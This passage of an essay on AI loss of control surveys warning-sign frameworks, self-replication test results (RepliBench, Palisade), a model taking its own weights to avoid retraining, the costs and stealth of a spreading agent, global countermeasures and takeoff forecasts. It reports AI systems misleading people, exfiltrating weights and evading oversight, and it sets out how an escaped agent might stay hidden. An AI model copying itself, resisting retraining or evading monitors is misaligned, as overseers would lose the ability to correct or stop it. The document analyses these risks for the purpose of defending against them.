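The researchers left agents that escape human control for later work, although these are the most relevant cases here. Suppose a laboratory caught an agent that had defeated several security measures and was copying its own weights to an outside server. AI would clearly be responsible, and the copying would be hard to explain as an innocent mistake. If the laboratory caught it in time, people could still act. But nobody would have been hurt, and the only visible evidence might be computer logs, so the incident would be a much better warning for specialists than for the public.

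A different approach is to decide in advance which signs to look for. *Q&A* (2026), from the American research organization the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a system with five levels of severity, modeled on how intelligence analysts watch for signs of an attack. The institute expects people to lose control gradually. A model might first withhold information, then mislead people, and then act against their intentions, while seeming normal most of the time. The institute says some of this already happens in commercial products, where people often dismiss it as a "glitch."

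The important boundary is between levels 3 and 4, because people can still correct the problem at level 3 but may be losing that ability at level 4. Several worrying signs may appear together at level 3. At level 4, the system may be hiding what it does and working against safety measures. A human coalition should therefore aim to act at level 3 or earlier.

The signs may not arrive in this order. Models already mislead people in tests, which sounds like level 4, but their developers can still easily switch them off. A more capable agent might show only the signs of level 2 after people had already lost the ability to correct it. The levels help policymakers agree on what would worry them, but they don't make an agent's concealment easier to detect.

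### Acting before a disaster

Some people who worry about AI hope that a modest disaster would convince everyone else of the danger. One campaigner for a pause in AI development calls this hope a callous fantasy. In the campaigner's example, an AI in charge of intensive care equipment decides that patients would suffer less if they were dead, and kills several thousand of them. The news would come from one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power failure and another a faulty software update, while lawyers offered whatever explanation suited their clients. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

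On this view, an event becomes a warning only for people who already have some idea of what it would mean. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about COVID-19. They write that whether or not the virus came from a laboratory, the possibility should have been enough to end research that makes viruses more dangerous. The research continued, and the question became more political.

Their example of a strong response, the invasion of Iraq after the September 11 attacks, is not much more encouraging. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some American officials already wanted to overthrow its government and saw the attacks as an opportunity. A minor AI disaster might similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in several governments had prepared for one.

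One way to prepare is to ask politicians or generals now what evidence would persuade them, and get them to agree to act if they see it. This would make it harder for them to find excuses later. It would also reveal who is waiting for evidence that would come too late. For example, one AI researcher, when asked what would change his mind, said an AI would have to take control of a data center.

Looking for warnings has its own risks. People who think the danger is very great may be tempted to exaggerate weak evidence or even stage an incident. If they raise the alarm too often over trivial failures, others will stop listening.

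An essay from August 2026 argues that governments don't need a disaster to act. Its author has watched concern about AI grow for more than 15 years, and very quickly since the start of 2026. He thinks most people haven't been paying attention or don't understand the situation, rather than being indifferent. Public statements, incidents that hurt nobody, and other effects of AI such as job losses can change that. He also thinks comparisons with Chernobyl and similar disasters are misleading. Politicians could wait for those disasters before acting because their own lives were seldom at stake, whereas an AI takeover would threaten them as much as anyone.

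He compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had exploded one. But that foresight did not lead to restraint. The American government responded to the danger by trying to build the bomb before Germany could. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but they could not agree on the terms. Leaders who realize that AI could threaten their own lives might also decide that it is safest to get it first.

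A reader of the essay objected that most people's beliefs about such dangers are emotional, so an argument won't move people unless something makes the dangers vivid. He suggested that realistic scenarios, films or even a video game might do this without a disaster. The Utku and the !Kung had something similar in the stories about violent men that everyone in a band knew.

Some evidence suggests that milder warnings can work. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, once wrote that much stronger action on AI would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. By September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan report, he was calling on the industry to "pace the frontier" because safety work was not keeping up with capabilities. No AI had killed thousands of people in the meantime. It is hard to know how much that summer's incidents influenced him, and he was already more worried about AI than most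 executives.

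## What copying changes

The man who took other men's wives in an Arctic colony of outcasts lost his power when two people killed him. An AI agent can have many copies, so people have to stop every running copy and secure every set of weights. One model used in replication tests takes up about 119 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A drive in a drawer uses no electricity and sends no messages, so people looking for the agent would have little to notice.

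How hard the job is depends mainly on whose hardware holds the weights.

| Where the copies run | Who can stop them | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| On machines the developer owns or rents | The developer, or the company that runs the data center | Within minutes or hours of a decision |
| On the machines of people who downloaded released weights | Each person or company running a copy | Perhaps never completely, because nobody can recall the files |
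| On other people's hardware, without permission | The owner of the hardware or the network | Only after somebody finds them, which may take days or weeks |

### Copies that the developer can switch off

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to the models. A customer's request goes to a data center, and only the answer comes back. To withdraw a model, the company can refuse new requests and shut down the servers. Developers rent machines and sell access through one another's data centers, so several firms may have to cooperate, but they all know where the machines are.

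OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and they solved it in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). One agent would have to run nonstop for about 100 years to work as many hours. A firm would need months to hire 10,000 people, whereas OpenAI needed only enough computing power. But the agents ran on an internal system, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), so the company could presumably have stopped them all at once.

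The world's computers could run far more than 10,000 agents. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) roughly estimates the number of full-time "AI workers" at 6.8 million in early 2026. One of its methods is to calculate how many workers the revenue of AI companies, about $90 billion a year, would pay for. Each worker runs for 40 hours a week, like a human employee, so the same capacity would keep about 1.5 million agents running around the clock.

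*Data Insights* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6 times in a year. At that rate, capacity equivalent to 6.8 million workers in early 2026 would have grown to about 20 million by December, or between 4 and 5 million agents running nonstop. The 10,000 mathematics agents would then be about 0.2 percent of the total, although agents working on a very hard problem may each use much more computing power than average.

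Earlier forecasts were in a similar range or higher. *Counting AGIs* quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher who expected that 30 million copies of GPT-6 could run in parallel, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents" once AI matched people in general. How fast each copy thinks matters more than how many there are. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 percent of its computing power to run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed. Together they would do as much thinking per hour as 50 million people.

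People can also undo a shutdown, which makes it a less drastic sanction than killing a man. If the suspicion was wrong, the company can restart the model from the same weights. The main harm is that customers lose service in the meantime, which could be expensive.

A shutdown works only while the developer's controls work. AI agents write much of the leading companies' code, so copies of a model may help maintain the systems that would shut it down. If a hosted agent gets its weights out of the data center, the developer can no longer withdraw it.

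### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights. They can later take down the download page, but they can't recall the copies people already have. They also can't rely on the safety training, because anyone with the weights can train the model further and remove the restrictions.

Epoch AI calculates that open-weight models, whose weights are published, have lagged the best private models by an average of four months since January 2026. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher who used different benchmark scores, put the gap at about three months in December 2026.

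Anyone who relies on withdrawing a model therefore has a deadline. Suppose a laboratory discovers its newest model has a dangerous ability and locks the weights away. Within three or four months, people may be able to download another developer's model that is about as capable. A human coalition that needed six months to agree on rules for such models would then be too late to stop the ability from spreading.

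The deadline is less exact than these averages suggest. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cited a four-month gap on one broad index but an eight-month gap on a test of how long a task a model can complete. Long tasks are closer to what an agent would have to do to survive on its own, so an average over many benchmarks may make open models look more dangerous than they are.

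An open model with the same abilities is also not a copy of the private one, and it may have quite different goals. Publishing weights doesn't create an upstart, but it removes the easiest way of dealing with one, which is to switch the model off everywhere. Many of the people and companies running the model would probably switch it off if they had good reason to, but a few might refuse, and some would never hear about the problem.

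### Tests of whether models can copy themselves

An agent could also try to spread on its own to hardware whose owners never agreed to run it. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether models have the skills to do this, and the results have changed quickly.

RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, splits self-copying into four parts: obtaining the weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy, and keeping it running. In 15 of its 20 task groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

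The institute has tracked how models perform on 11 of these tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The 2025 models did well on simplified tasks for getting money and computing power but struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines.

A model that passes most of these tests might still fail at the whole job, because it would have to complete every step in order and without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60 percent chance of succeeding at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13 percent of the time.

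Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at the safety organization Palisade Research combined the steps in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. In more than 1,000 runs, they told an agent to break into a second computer and set up a working copy of a model there, with no human help. The Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, have public weights and copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

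| Model | Took control of the target | Copied the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |

These figures leave out runs in which the model refused. The Claude models could already break into the target reliably in May 2025, but Opus 4 usually failed to copy the weights, and Opus 4.5 usually copied them but failed to get the new copy to answer. Nine months after Opus 4 came out, Opus 4.6 had mostly overcome both problems. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5 to 33 percent with GPT-5.4. Many of the remaining failures happened because transfers timed out or models ran out of room in their working memory, problems that developers seem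 likely to fix for ordinary commercial reasons.

The copies could make further copies, though less reliably. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 percent of runs at the first step, 9 percent at the second and 6 percent at the third. With one attempt at each step, it would complete all three about once in 1,000 tries. But an agent can keep trying, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B completed all three steps. Starting from one instruction on a machine in Canada, it spread to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

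The test conditions were easy. Each target had one simple weakness and no defenses, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. Air and colleagues think an agent in the wild would have most trouble finding machines that are powerful enough, reachable and vulnerable, but they did not test that step. A private model would also have to steal its own weights before it could spread itself. Opus 4.6 would have to take them from Anthropic, and its 81 percent only measures how well it could install somebody else's model.

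An October 2026 review of the evidence is much more cautious. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies they examined had conflicting results. The rating describes the quality of the evidence and doesn't mean that replication is unlikely. The review covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it misses the models that did best in the Palisade tests.

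Its criticism of artificial tests does apply to Palisade's tests, however. Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities both realistically and responsibly. Releasing a spreading agent onto the internet to see how far it gets would be irresponsible. If people wait for realistic proof before they act, that proof is therefore likely to come from a real escape.

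A model that can spread may not tend to do so. In the Palisade tests, the models copied themselves because the researchers told them to. By the end of 2025, the UK institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. In an earlier experiment that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus took its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, but only after researchers had trained it on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests.

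Anthropic and OpenAI now give autonomous replication less formal weight. Anthropic's safety policy once listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped it. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. The companies may have good reasons, such as focusing on more direct dangers, but one of the clearer early warning signs no longer automatically leads to any action.

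### What a spreading agent would need

A copy of one of the smaller Qwen models can run on a single data-center chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, while a copy of the larger one needs two newer chips, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour together. Renting chips for a thousand copies of a small model would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day. An agent could pay for this indefinitely if each copy earned a couple of dollars an hour, but it would also have to deal with banks and cloud companies that check their customers' identities. The UK institute tests whether models can get money and computing power, and these were among the tasks they did best.

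An agent that stole computing power wouldn't have to pay for it, but could use only the computers it managed to break into. Only a small share of the computers reachable over the internet have suitable chips. There are still many such chips in total, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's supply is outside the top AI companies. An agent that took over one company's data centers would therefore still lack most of the world's AI chips, but no single company could remove an agent that had spread across most of them.

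Electricity would limit a large population of copies more than a small one. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) and used 1.9 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. That is about 1.1 kilowatts per chip, slightly less than an average American home uses. A thousand extra chips scattered across several countries would add little to anyone's electricity bill. A million copies with two chips each would be impossible to hide because they would need more chips and power than all of OpenAI had then.

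One set of weights on a server can handle many tasks at once, which favors agents in large data centers. An agent spread across stolen machines would need a full set of weights on each one, and its copies would communicate more slowly. It would probably be much weaker than the same agent in its developer's data center.

The agent would also have to stay hidden. Copying 119 gigabytes, keeping expensive chips busy and searching for new targets all leave traces, but companies that work with AI do the first two every day. The copies in the Palisade tests also used varying methods and settings, so a defender could not look for one fixed pattern. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder, according to security firm figures cited by Air and colleagues.

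Whether the agent spreads or dies out depends on how many successors each copy makes before somebody removes it, as with an infectious disease. If a copy tries *a* new targets a day, succeeds with probability *p*, and lasts *D* days, it makes on average

*n* = *a* × *p* × *D*

successors. The population grows if *n* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

Suppose that each copy finds one possible target a day and that owners need 10 days to remove it. With a success rate of 6 percent, *n* is 0.6, and the agent dies out without any special effort. With 33 percent, *n* is 3.3, and people would have to remove copies within three days on average to stop the growth. With 81 percent, they would have about 30 hours. The rate of one target a day is invented, and the success rates come from undefended machines, so real success rates would be lower. But the calculation shows why a modest improvement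 in a model can turn an escape that security staff would clean up routinely into one that spreads faster than they can remove it. People can stop the growth without catching every copy immediately, as long as they remove copies faster than new ones appear.

### Options against a dispersed agent

If people failed at that, they might consider measures that affect the whole world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three such measures for the research organization RAND. He assumed an agent that had spread worldwide, or soon would, and threatened people on a huge scale. He considered only steps the United States might take alone and at short notice.

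The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, which sends out a pulse that can damage electronics. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take about 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Nobody knows how well this would work. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse tenfold, and large data centers may be similarly protected. The pulse could do more damage to the electrical grid, but people need the grid too. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

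A second possibility is to shut down the internet so that copies can't spread or coordinate. The American government's easiest target would probably be the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve organizations that run its central servers are headquartered in the United States. But stored records would keep many websites reachable for about a day, and a capable agent could use the numerical addresses directly. Cutting the physical connections would be more thorough, but there are more than 1,000 active exchange points and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and the main groups of cables would disrupt most traffic without stopping it.

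Shutting down the internet would interfere with payments, emergency services, traffic control and the systems that run factories and utilities. The agent would also remain on every machine it had reached, and people would have to remove it without using the internet to organize the work.

In Carlsmith's example, an agent has too many backups to destroy, but governments might still be able to stop it by shutting down the internet. If Vermeer is right, they may be unable to shut it down, or doing so may not be enough to stop the agent. People could then pass the point of no return while still believing they had a last resort.

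Vermeer's remaining option is to fight the agent with other AI. What he calls "digital vermin" would copy itself onto the same machines and use up the computing power the agent needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would find the agent's copies and delete them. Both would do less damage than a pulse or a shutdown, and the hunters could legally use whole data centers while the agent had to rely on stolen machines. But a hunter would need enough independence to defeat a capable opponent, and the more independence it had, the harder it would be to control, so a coalition might defeat the agent and then face the same threat from the hunter.

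Vermeer concludes that none of these options is reliable, which makes prevention and planning with other countries more important. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, because they could not reach the whole world. Where people know which machines are involved, he expects local measures to work better than a nuclear pulse. Most escapes would presumably begin with a few copies in a few places, so his pessimism applies mainly when people respond after the agent has spread widely.

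People would also have to identify what they were fighting. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who was responsible, because other countries' response would depend on it. An agent that people mistook for a foreign government could gain time and start a conflict between the states that needed to cooperate against it.

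### How being identical helps people

Having many copies can also be a weakness, because what people learn about one copy applies to the rest. In 1988, the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, infected about a tenth of the machines on the internet within 24 hours. But every copy was the same program. Programmers at several universities took captured copies apart and circulated defenses within days.

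An AI model is harder to analyze than a short program because nobody can read its behavior directly from its billions of numbers. But researchers who captured a copy could test it in a sealed environment to learn what it looks for in a target, how it contacts other copies and what makes it stop.

Copies with the same weights can still behave differently. Qwen3.5-122B refused to take part in 77 of 124 runs at the first step of the Palisade tests, but in none of the 114 runs at the second step, where the situation was slightly different. A message that persuaded a captured copy to shut down might fail on another copy in the middle of a different task. Copies could also stop being identical if the agent retrained some of them or moved its work to another model. In a few of the Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from its own machine,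 although nobody had suggested this.

A shared weakness could still be the best chance of removing a dispersed agent completely. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and people have a method with a 99 percent chance of removing each one. If the outcomes are independent, about 10 copies will survive on average, and the chance of removing all 1,000 is roughly 1 in 23,000. If the survivors doubled every day, there would be 1,000 again within a week. But if the method exploits a flaw that every copy has, the outcomes are not independent, and the chance of removing them all could be close to 99 percent. People might be able to use such a flaw only once, because any surviving copies could find out what had happened and fix the flaw.

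## How fast the balance of power could shift

Removing an agent's copies is easier if the agent doesn't become more capable during the hunt. But security staff might be able to outwit an agent in March and have no chance against its successor by December, or the same change might take decades. People who expect it to be quick do so mostly because AI has begun to do AI research.

### When AI research speeds itself up

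Much AI research aims to improve software, either by getting a more capable model out of the same chips or by running an existing model with less computing power. When AI agents do this research, each improvement makes them better researchers or lets more of them run at once, so they find the next improvement sooner. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and later ones take more work.

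Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask which effect is stronger. Let *r* be the number of times that software doubles in efficiency when the total research ever done on it doubles. If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same, progress accelerates when

*r* > 1

Suppose the software has just doubled in efficiency, so research now goes twice as fast. Doubling it again requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long as the last one, so it is shorter if *r* is above 1. The table applies this formula, assuming the first doubling takes three months. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient.

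| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 74 months |
| 1 | The same | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 10 months |

Eth and Davidson conclude from data on past research that *r* could well be above 1. In a follow-up model from the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden let *r* range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2. That estimate makes acceleration a little more likely than not, but the range covers every row of the table, so ten doublings might take ten months or more than six years. The data also come from research done by humans, and AI researchers may run out of easy improvements at a different rate.

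*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, designs better chips, and builds more chips. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone could happen inside one company's data centers and would probably concentrate power in that company or its country. One that also involved chip factories and the rest of industry might start more gradually and would spread power across many countries.

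An AI agent's growth would be much easier to curb if it depended on new chip factories. A chip factory is hard to hide, and its owners, its suppliers and the host government could each refuse to cooperate. Physical limits probably won't help. Davidson and colleagues think effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) could grow by 20 to 30 factors of ten before reaching them.

### What could slow it down

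AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use a lot of computing power. Suppose that half the time in a research project goes into thinking and programming and half into running experiments. Agents that did the first half 50 times as fast would not quite double the speed of the project. Training a new model from scratch also takes months, however quickly somebody thought of the method. Eth and Davidson find possible ways around both limits, so they still think a runaway feedback loop could happen.

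The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, left retraining time out of its model until August 2026. Adding it made very fast takeoffs less likely, as the group describes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, suspected there were other slow steps nobody had thought of, so in a quarter of his simulations he set a minimum of six months between AI that can replace all of a company's programmers and AI that beats top experts at almost everything.

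Physical power takes longer to build. An agent that wanted to do without people would need its own power plants, factories and robots. As long as it depended on people to run these things, they could refuse. But it might be able to pay or deceive enough of them to keep working, and it would not need its own factories to prevent people from interfering with it. In the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarizes the alignment researcher's view that people could have very little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data center.

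### What the measured trend shows

Epoch AI's capability index combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would have taken about four months.

The most detailed evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks its staff spent at the company, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

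Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, though probably less in late 2025.

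AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's own claim was narrower, because it concerned well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the result applies to messier work, but that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

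A benchmark score measures what a model can do in a test, but an agent's power also depends on how many chips it controls, who relies on it, how much money it can spend and how hard people resist. Claude Fable 5.2 would score 174 whether one copy ran in a locked room or a million copies ran the world's banks, and it would keep that score but have no power if its developer switched it off.

A small rise in the score can also make a large difference to what an agent can do. In Palisade's replication tests, Claude models went from usually failing to usually succeeding in three months. At its usual rate, the Epoch index would have risen by only three or four points in that time.

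Revenue is a more direct measure of power than a test score because it reflects how much people will pay to use a model. The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. If that relationship held, faster progress would make revenue grow faster. But Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. One possible answer is that customers take time to find uses for a better model.

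### How the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the group's earlier scenario, AI 2027. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his middle estimate for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) used 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the group's model, and predicted slower progress.

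METR's November report prompted the largest revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, gave the superhuman researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

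METR's figures imply that AI progress had been about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave a speedup that large by November less than a 4 percent chance. This miss suggests that AI is moving faster than the group thought, but it is also a reason to be careful with the new dates. The group's methods put the arrival of the superhuman researcher anywhere from February 2027 to the middle of 2028, and it rushed the update out with a warning that the modeling might contain errors.

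In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely accepted METR's findings but changed his mind about what they implied. He argues that they concern the automation of AI research and provide no evidence about the next step, from an AI that is excellent at AI research to one that is excellent at everything. That step may require data about the rest of the world, which takes time to collect. He also thinks additional computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration.

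Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes an intermediate position, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He also asks why people needed a METR report to believe what the companies had already been saying about their own progress.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's effects to arrive more slowly than its capabilities, because people and organizations have to change before they can make much use of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor gave an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet. A factory owner who bought an electric motor still had to rearrange the factory to get much out of it.

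A forecast of slow adoption is compatible with a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, since one is about what AI changes outside the laboratory and the other is about what it can do inside. The two forecasts conflict if an agent can gain power without organizations adopting it. Slow adoption gives people more time to stop an agent that can gain power only through the jobs they give it. It protects them much less from an agent that can break into computers or manipulate the people who run them, and may even leave them with weaker defenses against it.

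Christiano is among those who think adoption may not matter much. He opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and people who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. This is close to what entrenchment means here. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he told his audience recent events were roughly what one might expect to see shortly before something really bad happened.

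In the interview with Patel a week later, he put the chance of a takeover over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed. He saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if they didn't slow down. If the risk of a takeover stayed at 10 percent a year, the total risk over three years would be about 27 percent.

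Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. The numbers are his judgment, and nobody can check them against past takeovers. His warning is still somewhat credible because in 2022 he argued, against Yudkowsky, that people could learn a great deal from weaker AIs.

### From a forecast to a window

Mowshowitz treats the date when AI reaches a given capability, the date of the point of no return, and the date of a visible takeover as separate. He thinks it possible but unlikely that people will pass the point of no return in 2027. Using a capabilities forecast to estimate roughly how long people would have to stop an AI therefore requires an assumption about when that window closes. One such assumption is that it closes when AI becomes better than top experts at almost everything.

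The fast case below assumes a superhuman researcher in September 2027, one of the AI Futures Project's extrapolations, and the second milestone at the end of that year. The slow case starts from METR's February forecast, which is older than its report on Anthropic. It then adds an invented five years to reach the second milestone, in case Tadepalli is right that data from outside AI research will take a long time to collect.

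| | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly all AI research | September 2027 | Early 2032 |
| AI beats top experts at almost everything | End of 2027 | Early 2037 |
| Window if METR's November 2026 report is the first sign | 14 months | 10 years |
| Window if people wait until AI does nearly all AI research | 3 to 4 months | 5 years |

In the fast case, a human coalition that needed six months to act would succeed if it started when METR published its report, but it would fail if it waited for AI to take over AI research, which would be a much clearer sign. In the slow case, it would have time to wait for that sign. People don't know which case they are in, and the AI Futures Project changed its estimate by more than a year between August and November.

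The window could be shorter than the table suggests, because an agent might not need to beat experts at everything to take over. It could also be longer, because people might keep control of a very capable AI if security is good or its goals are not dangerous.

Poor security could also rule out slowing down, one of the gentler options. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's argument that if a company slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its models or methods and race ahead. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks would take months, possibly six to twelve. In the fast case, that would use up much of the 14 months.

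### Why outsiders may start late

The table also assumes that outsiders see the first sign as soon as it appears. Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest models. A legislator or rival company that used public models to judge the danger would be relying on an older generation.

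A model can do harm even if its developer keeps it private, as Anthropic has said. It may work on the company's own code and research, where it could do damage that customers would not see.

The faster AI improves, the larger the gap between a company's private models and those the public knows about, even if the delay before release stays the same. At 14 points a year on the Epoch index, a model that a company has kept private for four months is about 5 points ahead of what the public knows about. At twice that rate, it is about 9 points ahead. Outsiders would then have less time to respond to a more capable agent.

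METR's assessment shows how hard it is to close this gap. METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to unreleased models, and they needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to measure an acceleration that went back about a year. Before they published, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is a real danger, because faster competitors would also shorten the time people have to stop an AI agent. But the redactions mean that outsiders have to accept METR's conclusions largely on trust.

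Secrecy was only part of the problem. If Mowshowitz is right, the companies had been saying for months that they were accelerating, and many people did not believe them or did not think about what it meant. The closest equivalent of forager gossip is AI company employees talking to one another and sometimes to a reporter.

### Losing influence without an upstart

If power shifted slowly, a coalition would have years to organize but might never have an obvious reason to. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI agent ever tried to seize power.

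One argument is that institutions serve people because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxes, soldiers and a population that mostly obeys, so they have to give people something in return. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies need fewer workers. If most taxes come from AI companies and machines do the policing, a government loses less by ignoring its citizens. These changes can reinforce one another, because companies that no longer depend on workers can use their money to influence laws in favor of further automation.

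Power could shift to AI without anyone intending it. A hospital might replace its billing staff with software to save money, and a ministry might use AI to draft regulations faster. If one company refuses to automate, its competitors may drive it out of business. Because no individual is seizing power in these cases, there is nobody for others to restrain by teasing or ignoring them.

Some of the steps are open to doubt. People who lost their jobs might keep their votes and property, and a democracy could tax the owners of AI for everyone's benefit. AI systems that did what their users wanted might also help ordinary people follow politics and defend their interests. But these protections depend on courts and officials continuing to respect people's rights when they no longer need those people. States that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison. Some have treated their citizens well,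 while others have found that they could rule without their citizens' consent.

A slow shift in power might not provoke resistance. In Powell's model of rival states, a state has no reason to go to war if its rival grows in small steps and compensates it for each one, even though the state ends up much weaker. People losing influence to AI might likewise get cheaper goods and better medicine at each step, and so have good reason to accept it.

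### How settled peoples came to have rulers

The balance of power may have shifted in a similar way before. For most of the human past, people foraged and moved often. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* (Khan, 2026) dates settled life and farming to around 10,000 years ago in the Near East and as late as 4,000 years ago in parts of northern Europe. Hierarchy grew along with settlement and farming.

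Farming itself may not have been essential. Seabright, Stieglitz and Van der Straeten (2021) note in *Evaluating social contract theory in the light of evolutionary social science* that some foragers also settled down, stored surplus food and owned property, and that these groups had marked differences in status. Boehm left this kind of society out of his later database.

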